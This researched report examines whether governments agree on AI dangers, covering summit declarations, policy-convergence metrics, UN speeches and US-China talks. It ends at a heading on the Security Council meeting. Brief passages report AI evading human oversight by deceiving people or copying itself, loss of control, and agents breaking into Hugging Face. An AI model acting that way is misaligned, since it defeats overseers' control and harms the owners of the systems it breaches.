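# Do governments agree on the dangers of AI? Shared recognition of risk and the limits of agreement on measures

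## What it means for governments to agree about AI risk

Governments have discussed the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at international summits since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Many of them say the technology could change economies and security on a large scale and do grave harm. Whether they agree about AI risk depends on what counts as agreement. Two governments can name the same danger and still differ over how serious it is, whether they have a duty to act, which rule to adopt, and whether outsiders may check that they follow it.

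The United States and China both considered AI dangerous enough to need an emergency channel, but they set no shared limit on developing it. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) described the dialogue as carrying no commitment to slow AI development. President Donald Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

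### The technology and its dangers

Most of this diplomacy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or code and making images. Because newer models keep overtaking older ones, lawmakers must either revise their rules for frontier AI often or tie them to something measurable. One option is a compute threshold, which places special duties on developers who train a model using more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

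Governments repeatedly mention four dangers of such models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science, covers each in a separate part. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided its writing.

- **Cyberattack.** People can use AI to help break into computer systems. Bengio and colleagues point to AI companies' own security analyses, according to which malicious actors and state-associated groups already do so.
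- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A model might give someone without training the help they need to make one. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out.
- **Mass manipulation.** AI can produce persuasive material cheaply and in quantity, and in experiments it can be as effective as what people write.
- **Loss of control.** AI systems would act outside anyone's control, and people would find it hard or impossible to regain it.

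Bengio and colleagues class the attacks, the weapons and the manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a kind of malfunction. The distinction matters for diplomacy because states have long experience of hostile hackers, poison gas and propaganda, whereas loss of control can happen without an enemy. A government can take AI-assisted terrorism very seriously while thinking loss of control far-fetched. A state that fears AI-assisted hacking may also want that ability for itself. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether two governments agree about each danger than whether they agree about "AI risk" in general.

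Governments speak of AI's potential to transform economies, science and military power as well as its dangers. This potential gives them reason both to be cautious and to hurry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The forewords welcoming the *International AI Safety Report* contain a milder version of the same split. Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, presented shared understanding of AI as a way to build trust, adoption and growth, while Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

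### Policy convergence and how to measure it

Political scientists use the term policy convergence for policies becoming more similar over time, which is different from being similar at one moment. Bennett (1991), in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, came to the subject from data protection, having found that Europe and the United States were converging on legal remedies for personal data held in automated systems. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) follows Bennett in defining convergence broadly, as the tendency of policies to be or become more alike. Including "be" weakens the definition, since two countries that have always had the same rule have not converged.

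*Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) defines convergence as growing similarity over time. In *Introduction*, Knill (2005) says that a claim of convergence must specify which characteristic of the policy has become more similar, in which jurisdictions and over what period. The characteristic may be an objective (keep terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen), an instrument (a test before a model's release) or a setting (the number of FLOPs above which the test becomes compulsory). Knill also separates convergence from its causes. Policies can become more alike because governments copy each other, bargain, or react separately to the same event.

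Holzinger and Knill use three measures.

The *degree* of policy convergence between two dates is the fall in the standard deviation of countries' scores. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average. It is σ = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n), where xᵢ is the score of country i, x̄ the average score and n the number of countries.

The *direction* is the shift of the average, upwards towards stricter regulation or downwards towards laxer regulation. Holzinger and Knill warn that this measure works only for policies that come in degrees. It is seldom obvious which of two instruments is stricter, such as a duty to report incidents and a duty to test models.

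The *scope* is the number of countries and policies that converge, out of all those under study. It can be small even when the degree of convergence is high, because a few countries may adopt similar policies that differ greatly from everyone else's.

### Divergence within convergence

Governments can also converge on one aspect of a policy while differing on another. Faveri and Bhasin use the term "divergence within convergence" for cases where jurisdictions adopt similar general language but choose different ways of carrying it out. Of the 74 national AI strategies they examined, 68 included ethical AI use as a principle, while fewer than 30 listed legislative and regulatory efforts among their approaches.

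Faveri and Bhasin trace the idea to *Convergence and Divergence in ‘New Governance’ Arrangements* (Howlett and Rayner, 2006), which compared how countries manage forests and fisheries. The paper found "limited convergence" in general aims and ideas, and significant divergence in the tools for implementing them. Faveri and Bhasin overstate both findings when they write that states converged on goals and "diverged completely" on implementation.

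This pattern is not a general rule. Knill reports the political scientist Peter Hall's argument that countries should converge more easily on instruments than on ideas, because ideas are embedded in deep beliefs and hard to change, while instruments and their settings are easier to adjust. Knill adds that other scholars dispute this. The two views are compatible if signing up to a general goal requires little of a government. In that case, a government can adopt the language of "safe AI" without changing its mind about anything, and the apparent convergence on ideas is partly a convergence on vocabulary.

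Suppose an analyst scores five imaginary states from 0 to 4 on recognition and on measures, in 2023 and again in 2026. For recognition, a state gets one point for each of the four dangers above that it has publicly acknowledged. For measures, it gets one point for each of these rules it has in force: a test before release, a compute threshold, a duty to report incidents and a limit on development.

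| Invented state | Recognition 2023 | Recognition 2026 | Measures 2023 | Measures 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

The average recognition score in 2023 is 2, and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Their mean is 2, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2, or 1.41. By 2026 the standard deviation has fallen to 0.49 and the average has risen, so the five states have converged upwards. On measures, the average has doubled, but the standard deviation has grown from 0.75 to 1.20. The states are doing more on average but have become less alike, which is divergence with common movement in the same direction in Holzinger and Knill's scheme. States D and E have drawn level at 3 and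 are further ahead of A than before.

The choice of statistic can reverse the conclusion. Knill lists several alternatives to the standard deviation, including countries' distance from an exemplary model. If the model here is a state with all four rules, the average distance falls from 3.2 to 2.4, so an analyst could truthfully report that governments are converging on measures, using the same table that shows divergence by standard deviation.

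Counting also hides differences between states. States B and C both score 1 for measures in 2026, but B may have a reporting duty and C a compute threshold, in which case they share no rule. The recognition score cannot exceed 4, so state E's score could not rise, and some of the narrowing comes from the others reaching the maximum. A scale that separated a passing mention of a danger from a considered judgement of its gravity might show more disagreement.

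### Five steps of agreement

A finer yardstick divides agreement into five steps. The sentences in the table are invented and all concern the same danger.

| Step | What a government might say |
|---|---|
| Naming a danger | "Advanced AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon." |
| Judging it serious | "We rank this among the gravest threats to our people." |
| Accepting a duty to act | "Governments, including ours, must reduce this danger." |
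| Adopting the same measure | "From January our companies will run the same test before release as yours." |
| Accepting verification and enforcement | "Your inspectors may check the tests, and we will accept penalties if our companies skip them." |

Risk recognition requires only that a government publicly state that AI poses a given danger. Mitigation requires governments to adopt specific measures meant to reduce that danger. Verification is how one state can check that another is keeping an agreement.

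Later steps toward agreement demand much more of governments than early ones. A government can name a danger in a speech, but verification may require it to let a rival's officials inspect laboratories that it regards as the source of its future power. Governments can also have legitimate reasons to stop at an early step. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI's capabilities grow quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave its people exposed. Two governments with the same view of a danger can therefore disagree about whether to act yet.

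States do not always take the steps in order. Two states may adopt the same measure for different reasons, or before they agree on how serious the danger is. The US-China incident channel is a limited joint measure. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using it or what each side would have to tell the other. In November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. This shared principle concerns the use of AI rather than its development, and in the remarks AsiaOne reported, Bessent mentioned no way for either side to check that the other follows it.

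### Why statements are imperfect evidence of belief

Researchers cannot observe what a government believes, if it has beliefs at all. They can only study what it says and does, and officials choose their words for several purposes at once.

In diplomacy, negotiators look for wording that everyone can accept, and each side then writes its own account of the result. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the same agreement but called the technology "artificial intelligence" throughout. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement on the summit was one page long and gave little detail, as Wu observed in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). When two governments publish different names for the technology they have agreed to discuss, matching wording elsewhere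 in their statements is weak evidence that they share a view.

Officials also speak to audiences at home. Stan reported that after the September summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". A reader in Beijing could take this as a statement of how far Washington would go, but the wording fits at least as well with an attempt to reassure American supporters who dislike international bodies.

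Bargaining can also distort what governments say about risk. A state that is behind in a technology gains from restraint that holds back the leader, while the leader gains from avoiding it. At the September summit Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in advanced chips. Xi's position is consistent with a fear of losing control of AI and with a wish to slow the Americans down, and he may well have both motives. Conversely, a government that is privately alarmed may play down a danger to avoid demands for regulation.

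Statements deserve more weight when a government repeats them over years, makes them against its own interest or turns them into binding rules. Even binding rules should be read with care, since Holzinger and Knill caution that adopting a programme is a poor predictor of implementing it. Judging whether governments agree therefore takes several kinds of evidence. Joint declarations record the words that many governments will sign together, while speeches and votes at the United Nations show what each will say or support in its own name. Systematic comparisons of policy documents cover more countries in less depth, and one government's statements over several years can show a change of position. Laws and the record of US-China talks are evidence about the later steps, when governments start having to give something up to agree. Explaining why governments agree or disagree takes evidence on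 causes, formal models and experiments, and the history of earlier dangers that states recognised together.

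## What governments signed together: the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have issued legally non-binding joint statements at four international AI summits since November 2023. The table shows where each statement falls on the five steps of agreement, for severe dangers only, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of control.

| Text | Signatories | US | UK | China | Furthest step on severe danger |
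|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Duty to act, "as appropriate" |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | None, though leaders accept a duty to address AI risk in general |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Duty to act, with a plan to define thresholds |
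| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and regional blocs | No | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund at first, 91 signatories within days | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Bletchley and New Delhi were the only summits where the US, the UK and China all signed the text. The Bletchley text uses the word "catastrophic", while the New Delhi text does not contain the word "risk".

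### Bletchley: catastrophic harm, with the US and China both signing

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They traced the risk to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI might amplify disinformation. The declaration therefore covers, in some form, all four dangers that governments usually mention. The signatories included Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, so support extended beyond the West. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

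The signatories were more guarded about what they would do, and none promised to run a particular test or set a limit. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. They planned to support a network of safety research and to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report. Each country would also develop its own policies, including testing tools and ways to evaluate models, and the signatories recognised that their approaches might differ. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

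A smaller group discussed testing the next day. *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with ten AI companies, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. So at Bletchley, China joined in describing the danger but was already absent from the group discussing a specific measure.

### Seoul: closer to a measure, without China

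The Seoul summit produced one text from leaders and a sharper one from ministers. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and referred to "the broad range of risks from AI" without singling out a severe one. They supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. In an annex, they listed steps that "may" follow, such as sharing information about models and monitoring incidents.

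The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two severe risks. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying and adapting itself without permission. This was more specific than Bletchley's "issues of control", because someone could in principle test a model for these behaviours.

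Ministers also came closer to adopting a measure. They accepted a role in setting up frameworks for managing frontier AI risk in their own jurisdictions and in promoting outside evaluation of models that might pose severe risks. Their safety institutes planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to work together on guidelines for testing. The most specific plan was to identify thresholds, points fixed in advance at which the risk would be severe without precautions. Ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. If they had agreed on the thresholds and applied them, they would have reached the fourth step, adopting the same measure.

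China signed neither text. Chinese officials attended in person and joined the safety discussions, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK Government, 2024). MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but did not rule out future participation. None of these accounts gives China's reason. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new to it. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a government rejected the wording, and even weaker evidence that it had stopped believing in the danger.

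### Paris: two refusals for different reasons

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment, jobs, culture and the environment. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (2025) counted 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, that signed the final statement. The short statement covers access to AI, labour markets, sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories agreed to launch a platform and incubator for public-interest AI and to create a network of observatories on AI and employment. They also promised more work on AI's environmental impact, without substantial commitments.

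The Paris statement said almost nothing about severe risk. CSIS found that AI safety seemed to have "disappeared from the official summit documents". In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh saw only "the most cursory allusion" to Bletchley's aims in a leaked draft. The EU's member states approved the statement on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, with every delegation voting in favour (*End of Written Procedure*, Council of the European Union, 2025). France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, which had all signed the severe-risk wording in Seoul, therefore accepted a text without it.

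Law Gazette reported that the US declined to give its reasons. CSIS relayed reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Times* reported during the summit that the US had stipulated there be no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impacts or the United Nations. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety".

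The UK had the opposite complaint. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2025), a minister said that the UK agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and wanted a better answer to "harder questions around national security". Baroness Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter five months later. On the day itself, Downing Street had also objected that the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025) that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

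Signatures alone do not show whether a government had become more or less concerned about AI safety. The US and the UK both declined to sign the statement, but the UK's public reasons suggest that it wanted more about danger in the text, while the US reportedly wanted less. China signed, but signing did not require it to do anything about severe risk.

### New Delhi: more signatures and no mention of risk

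India's AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The US and the UK signed again, this time alongside China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The total had reached 91 by 24 February, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026).

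The words "risk", "safety", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration, whereas "risk" occurs well over a dozen times in the Bletchley text. The nearest equivalent at New Delhi is a paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. There is no mention of weapons, loss of control or thresholds.

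The declaration mentions several new initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of tools for trustworthy AI and a network of scientific institutions. Governments mostly "take note of" or "recognise" them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and no government committed to doing anything by a set date.

Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the New Delhi list. These 26 governments acknowledged possible catastrophe from AI in 2023 but were willing in 2026 to sign a text on AI that did not mention it. They had notice of the omission, because a revised draft of 10 February, circulated in Brussels as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is nearly identical to the final version. Negotiators had either removed any severe-risk wording by then or never included it.

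The UK's signature is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, because the New Delhi text contains nothing on national security and is no clearer on global governance than the Paris text. Perhaps ministers cared more about relations with India or about staying aligned with the United States, or perhaps the objections the UK gave in 2025 were not its only reasons. The American signature is easier to understand, since the declaration could have been drafted to win the Trump administration's support. It mentions neither existential risk nor the United Nations, treats the environment mainly as a question of energy efficiency, and includes a promise to respect national sovereignty.

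As the British record illustrates, a signature shows only that a government found the wording acceptable at the time, not what it believes or intends.

### What became of the Seoul thresholds

The plan to define thresholds is the best test of whether summit statements lead to measures, because it had a specific subject and a deadline. The British government described it as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", but ministers had written of a "plan" and an "ambition", and had not said that the thresholds would be the same for everyone.

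Preparatory work began at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its public consultation, *Seeking your views* (2024), began with basic questions, such as how far thresholds based on computing power were appropriate and what should happen when a system exceeds one. Alongside it, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to experts in September and October 2024. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part.

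The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that different purposes need different kinds of threshold. They split over compute thresholds, which are easy to measure but which developers can game and which quickly go out of date. They also did not agree on how many levels there should be or how to justify any particular one. Schuett and colleagues concluded that it remained unclear "what specific thresholds would be appropriate". They caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable, so the results may overstate support for them.

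Before the Paris summit, *AI risk thresholds*, by the Centre for Future Generations, urged the Seoul signatories to begin agreeing on international thresholds there. The subject came up at a side event on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and the OECD's nuclear agency. According to the organisers' account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2025), participants compared AI with aviation, where American regulators limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour.

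Participants saw two obstacles to setting a comparable figure for AI. Frontier systems keep changing and have little history of accidents from which to estimate a probability. They also have so many uses that it is hard to list what could go wrong. Others replied that nuclear power was also young when its regulators began discussing thresholds. The organisers still had open questions about how to measure risk, build consensus and respond when a system crosses a threshold.

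Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* (2025) says that Paris ignored the Seoul promises "entirely". That is unfair to the people at the side event but accurate about what governments did. A year later, the New Delhi text did not mention thresholds either. Work on the related idea of red lines, limits that AI must never cross, was still at the workshop stage. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session at which 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify which risks were unacceptable and how to enforce a ban.

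Companies made commitments that went much further than anything ministers had signed. At Seoul, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit and to define thresholds of intolerable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that they would "not … develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep it below those thresholds.

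Compliance was patchy. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil-society tracker that found, after the deadline, that six companies had met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Later in 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. The published frameworks cover similar dangers, but each company chooses its own thresholds. Ministers had meant to help set these thresholds, but neither of the next two summits produced a proposal that governments adopted.

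### Decay, or the price of a wider membership?

The summits can appear to show agreement breaking down. Governments warned of "catastrophic" harm in 2023, planned to set thresholds in 2024, and signed a text in 2026 that did not mention risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the Paris summit had "revealed deep fractures in international AI governance".

The main reply is that the meetings grew. The Bletchley summit admitted about 100 people representing 30 countries, whereas Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which CSIS thought made consensus much harder. If each government will accept only so strong a description of the danger, a text that everyone signs can be no stronger than the least willing government accepts. Adding a government can lower that limit but cannot raise it. On this view, the New Delhi text could be weaker than Bletchley's even if no government had changed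 its mind.

Membership explains only part of the change in the summits' wording. The ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul also signed the ministerial statement, which has far stronger language and nearly three times as many signatories, so the leaders could evidently have accepted more than they wrote. The wording also depends on a summit's purpose and who sets its agenda, as well as on what the most reluctant member will accept.

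Wider membership explains Paris even less well. If the report in *The Times* was right, pressure to leave out existential risk came from the US, which had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, so a meeting restricted to the original signatories would have faced the same demand. Membership may have mattered more at New Delhi, where 61 of the 87 countries on the embassy's list had not been at Bletchley. Even there, the original signatories could have issued their own stronger statement alongside the main one, as a smaller group had done at Bletchley. The separate commitments made at New Delhi were voluntary promises by companies about data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

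Some observers welcomed the change. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green (2025), in *Expert Comment*, called the Paris declaration a "welcome shift" away from the earlier focus on AI safety, although they thought the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, considered Paris a success because it rebalanced attention among AI's risks. Governments that care most about jobs or access to computing power may agree more on those subjects than they ever did on catastrophic risks.

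The decay reading is therefore accurate about the texts, which lost their wording on severe danger as the number of signing countries tripled. It is still unproven that the governments' separate positions have moved apart, because a joint text shows only the words they all agreed to sign. The clearest evidence of a changed position concerns the US.

Both sides of this argument can support splitting the summits in two. Before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that countries with advanced AI and the leading companies should meet on the governance of the most capable systems, while a broader group discussed AI in the public interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh also favoured a separate process for security, partly because a narrow one would threaten American policy less. But the countries left out of the smaller group would bear the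 consequences of an accident without a say in preventing it.

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, so that governments could concentrate on existing commitments, including those at the UN. Governments at Bletchley and Seoul had ended their texts by looking forward to the next meeting, but the New Delhi declaration doesn't name one. The UN has started its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states had a seat at the first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), and the second will take place in New York in May 2027.

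## What governments say and how they vote at the United Nations

Every September, leaders or ministers from almost all of the United Nations' 193 member states address the General Assembly in a week of speeches called the General Debate. Each government decides what to say in its own speech, which lasts about fifteen minutes, so discussing AI leaves less time for wars, debt or the climate. The speeches therefore show each year what states choose to say about AI without being required to mention it. Votes on resolutions provide different evidence, because delegations must accept or reject wording that someone else proposed, and the UN records which states voted against.

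### The General Debate from 2017 to 2025

UN Secretary-General António Guterres mentioned AI in his 2017 speech, and by his own count only two other leaders used the term that year. In September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, he said AI was "on everyone's lips".

Some speakers in 2023 looked beyond present-day harms. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned of threats to democracy, jobs and computer systems, of wars driven by AI, and of the possibility that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, expected the main risks of frontier AI to come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". President Joe Biden promised to work with competitors as well as allies to protect people from AI's "most profound risk". But Malta's prime minister complained of "deluded media headlines about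 the machines taking over". Many other worries concerned more immediate problems. Italy feared for the job market, and Barbados feared for a democracy whose citizens no longer share the same facts.

In 2023, governments mostly asked for places to discuss AI. Spain offered to host a future international AI agency, South Korea planned a forum, and Dowden pointed to the coming summit at Bletchley while doubting that anyone could "hold back the tide". China wanted the UN to be the main channel for creating a framework for governing AI, with full respect for each country's own practices. On the five steps of agreement, these governments had named dangers and accepted a duty to act, but had not proposed a particular rule for developers.

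By 2024 the language was stronger. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that Guterres called the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, particularly AI, two "existential threats". Biden said there might be "no greater test of our leadership than how we deal with AI". Under the same heading of existential threats, the journal included warnings by Biden and by Greek and Peruvian speakers about disinformation and elections. These dangers are serious but very different from human extinction or loss of control, and a simple count of speeches about "existential" risk would have combined them.

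Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025) divided the 2025 speeches into 1,281 distinct arguments, of which 297, or 23 percent, concerned AI and digital issues. Human analysts and AI software did the sorting together. The figure shows that AI had become an ordinary subject of the debate, but for several reasons it is a poor measure of concern about danger.

The category includes digital matters other than AI, such as unequal access to the internet. Every argument also counts once, whatever its content, so Guyana's plan for a large data centre adds as much to the total as the Philippines' warning that AI carries "profound risks". Digital Watch says that its main focus was on AI and digital technologies, so its analysts may have split those passages into more arguments than others. Some entries also look unreliable. The entries for Costa Rica and Latvia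 contain the same three sentences on AI's benefits, and those for Greece and Zimbabwe share a sentence. Either the speeches were similar and the summary merged them, or the software assigned one country's argument to another.

The list is more useful as evidence of governments' priorities. Many of the entries on AI are about who will gain from it. Nigeria said that AI must stand for "Africa included", Egypt wanted better access for developing countries, and Bangladesh warned of a generation left out and open to "harmful temptations". Digital Watch also counted 54 proposals by individual countries, and only three of those it lists mention AI. Slovakia would host a summit on education and AI, and Britain would use AI against fraud. The United States announced an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, while governments elsewhere fear that AI will increase the danger from such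 weapons.

Many governments talk about access because they lack computing power for AI. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures showing that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such centre. A government without one has no frontier developer to restrain. It may believe that loss of control is possible and still use its few minutes of speaking time to ask for computing power. It may also suspect that limits on development would preserve the present gap. If a government doesn't mention a danger in these speeches, that is therefore weak evidence that it dismisses the danger.

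### September 2026: "responsible pacing" and a "globalist scheme"

A year later, the debate had moved to how fast AI was being developed and who should control it. At a press conference on 16 September 2026, Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he also said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, impossible to verify and unevenly applied. He was calling for verification, the fifth step, but as Secretary-General he has no vote and no power to carry it out.

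On 21 September, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief about an incident that July, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next day, Guterres opened the General Debate with his farewell address. He asked countries to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and said that killer robots "must have no place in our future" (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). His request on pacing was milder than a call to stop, since he asked governments to make slower development possible but didn't say when it should happen. He also proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight (China Daily, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He recommended that the United States and China hold a dialogue like the one between Washington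 and Moscow during the Cold War.

Trump spoke less than an hour later and said that his country "totally rejects" efforts to set up what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. He compared people who warn that AI will "kill us all" with people who had warned about global warming. He conceded that every major technology "brings challenges, and superintelligence is no exception". China Daily also quotes him as saying "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", though he added that the United States would watch the technology closely and keep its lead safely and responsibly.

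In the same speech, Trump said the American government would officially call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" undersold it, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). The leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence". Researchers and campaigners generally use "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people, often as a warning, so a program that counted the word as a sign of alarm would wrongly count Trump's praise of AI as fear of it.

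His speech also does not show everything his government would accept. American and Chinese officials were then preparing the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to later that week. As a direct line to Beijing, the channel is compatible with Trump's rejection of control by international bodies.

Other governments asked for more than they did in 2023. Just before the debate, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI and warned that it could develop faster than the ability to control it. RTL Today noted that neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, counts 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, in a declaration that AI must stay under human control. That is about one in nine UN members, and it does not include the two states that matter most for frontier AI.

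Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. He wrote that "dozens of leaders" had called for urgent action against uncontrollable systems. That description fits the declaration better than it fits the debate as a whole, where leaders who wanted more control often had different things in mind:

- President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted the capacity to audit AI models, and cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity. He also said that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models.
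- President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil attacked a handful of companies for running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN.
- President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea was mainly concerned that AI would deepen inequality, and offered to host a global AI hub.
- President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine feared that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and wanted peace before that point.

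Nobody on this list asked for a halt to AI systems that improve themselves, which was one of Aguirre's demands. News reports also concentrate on prominent leaders, so they show what some important governments wanted in 2026 but not how common each view was among other governments.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

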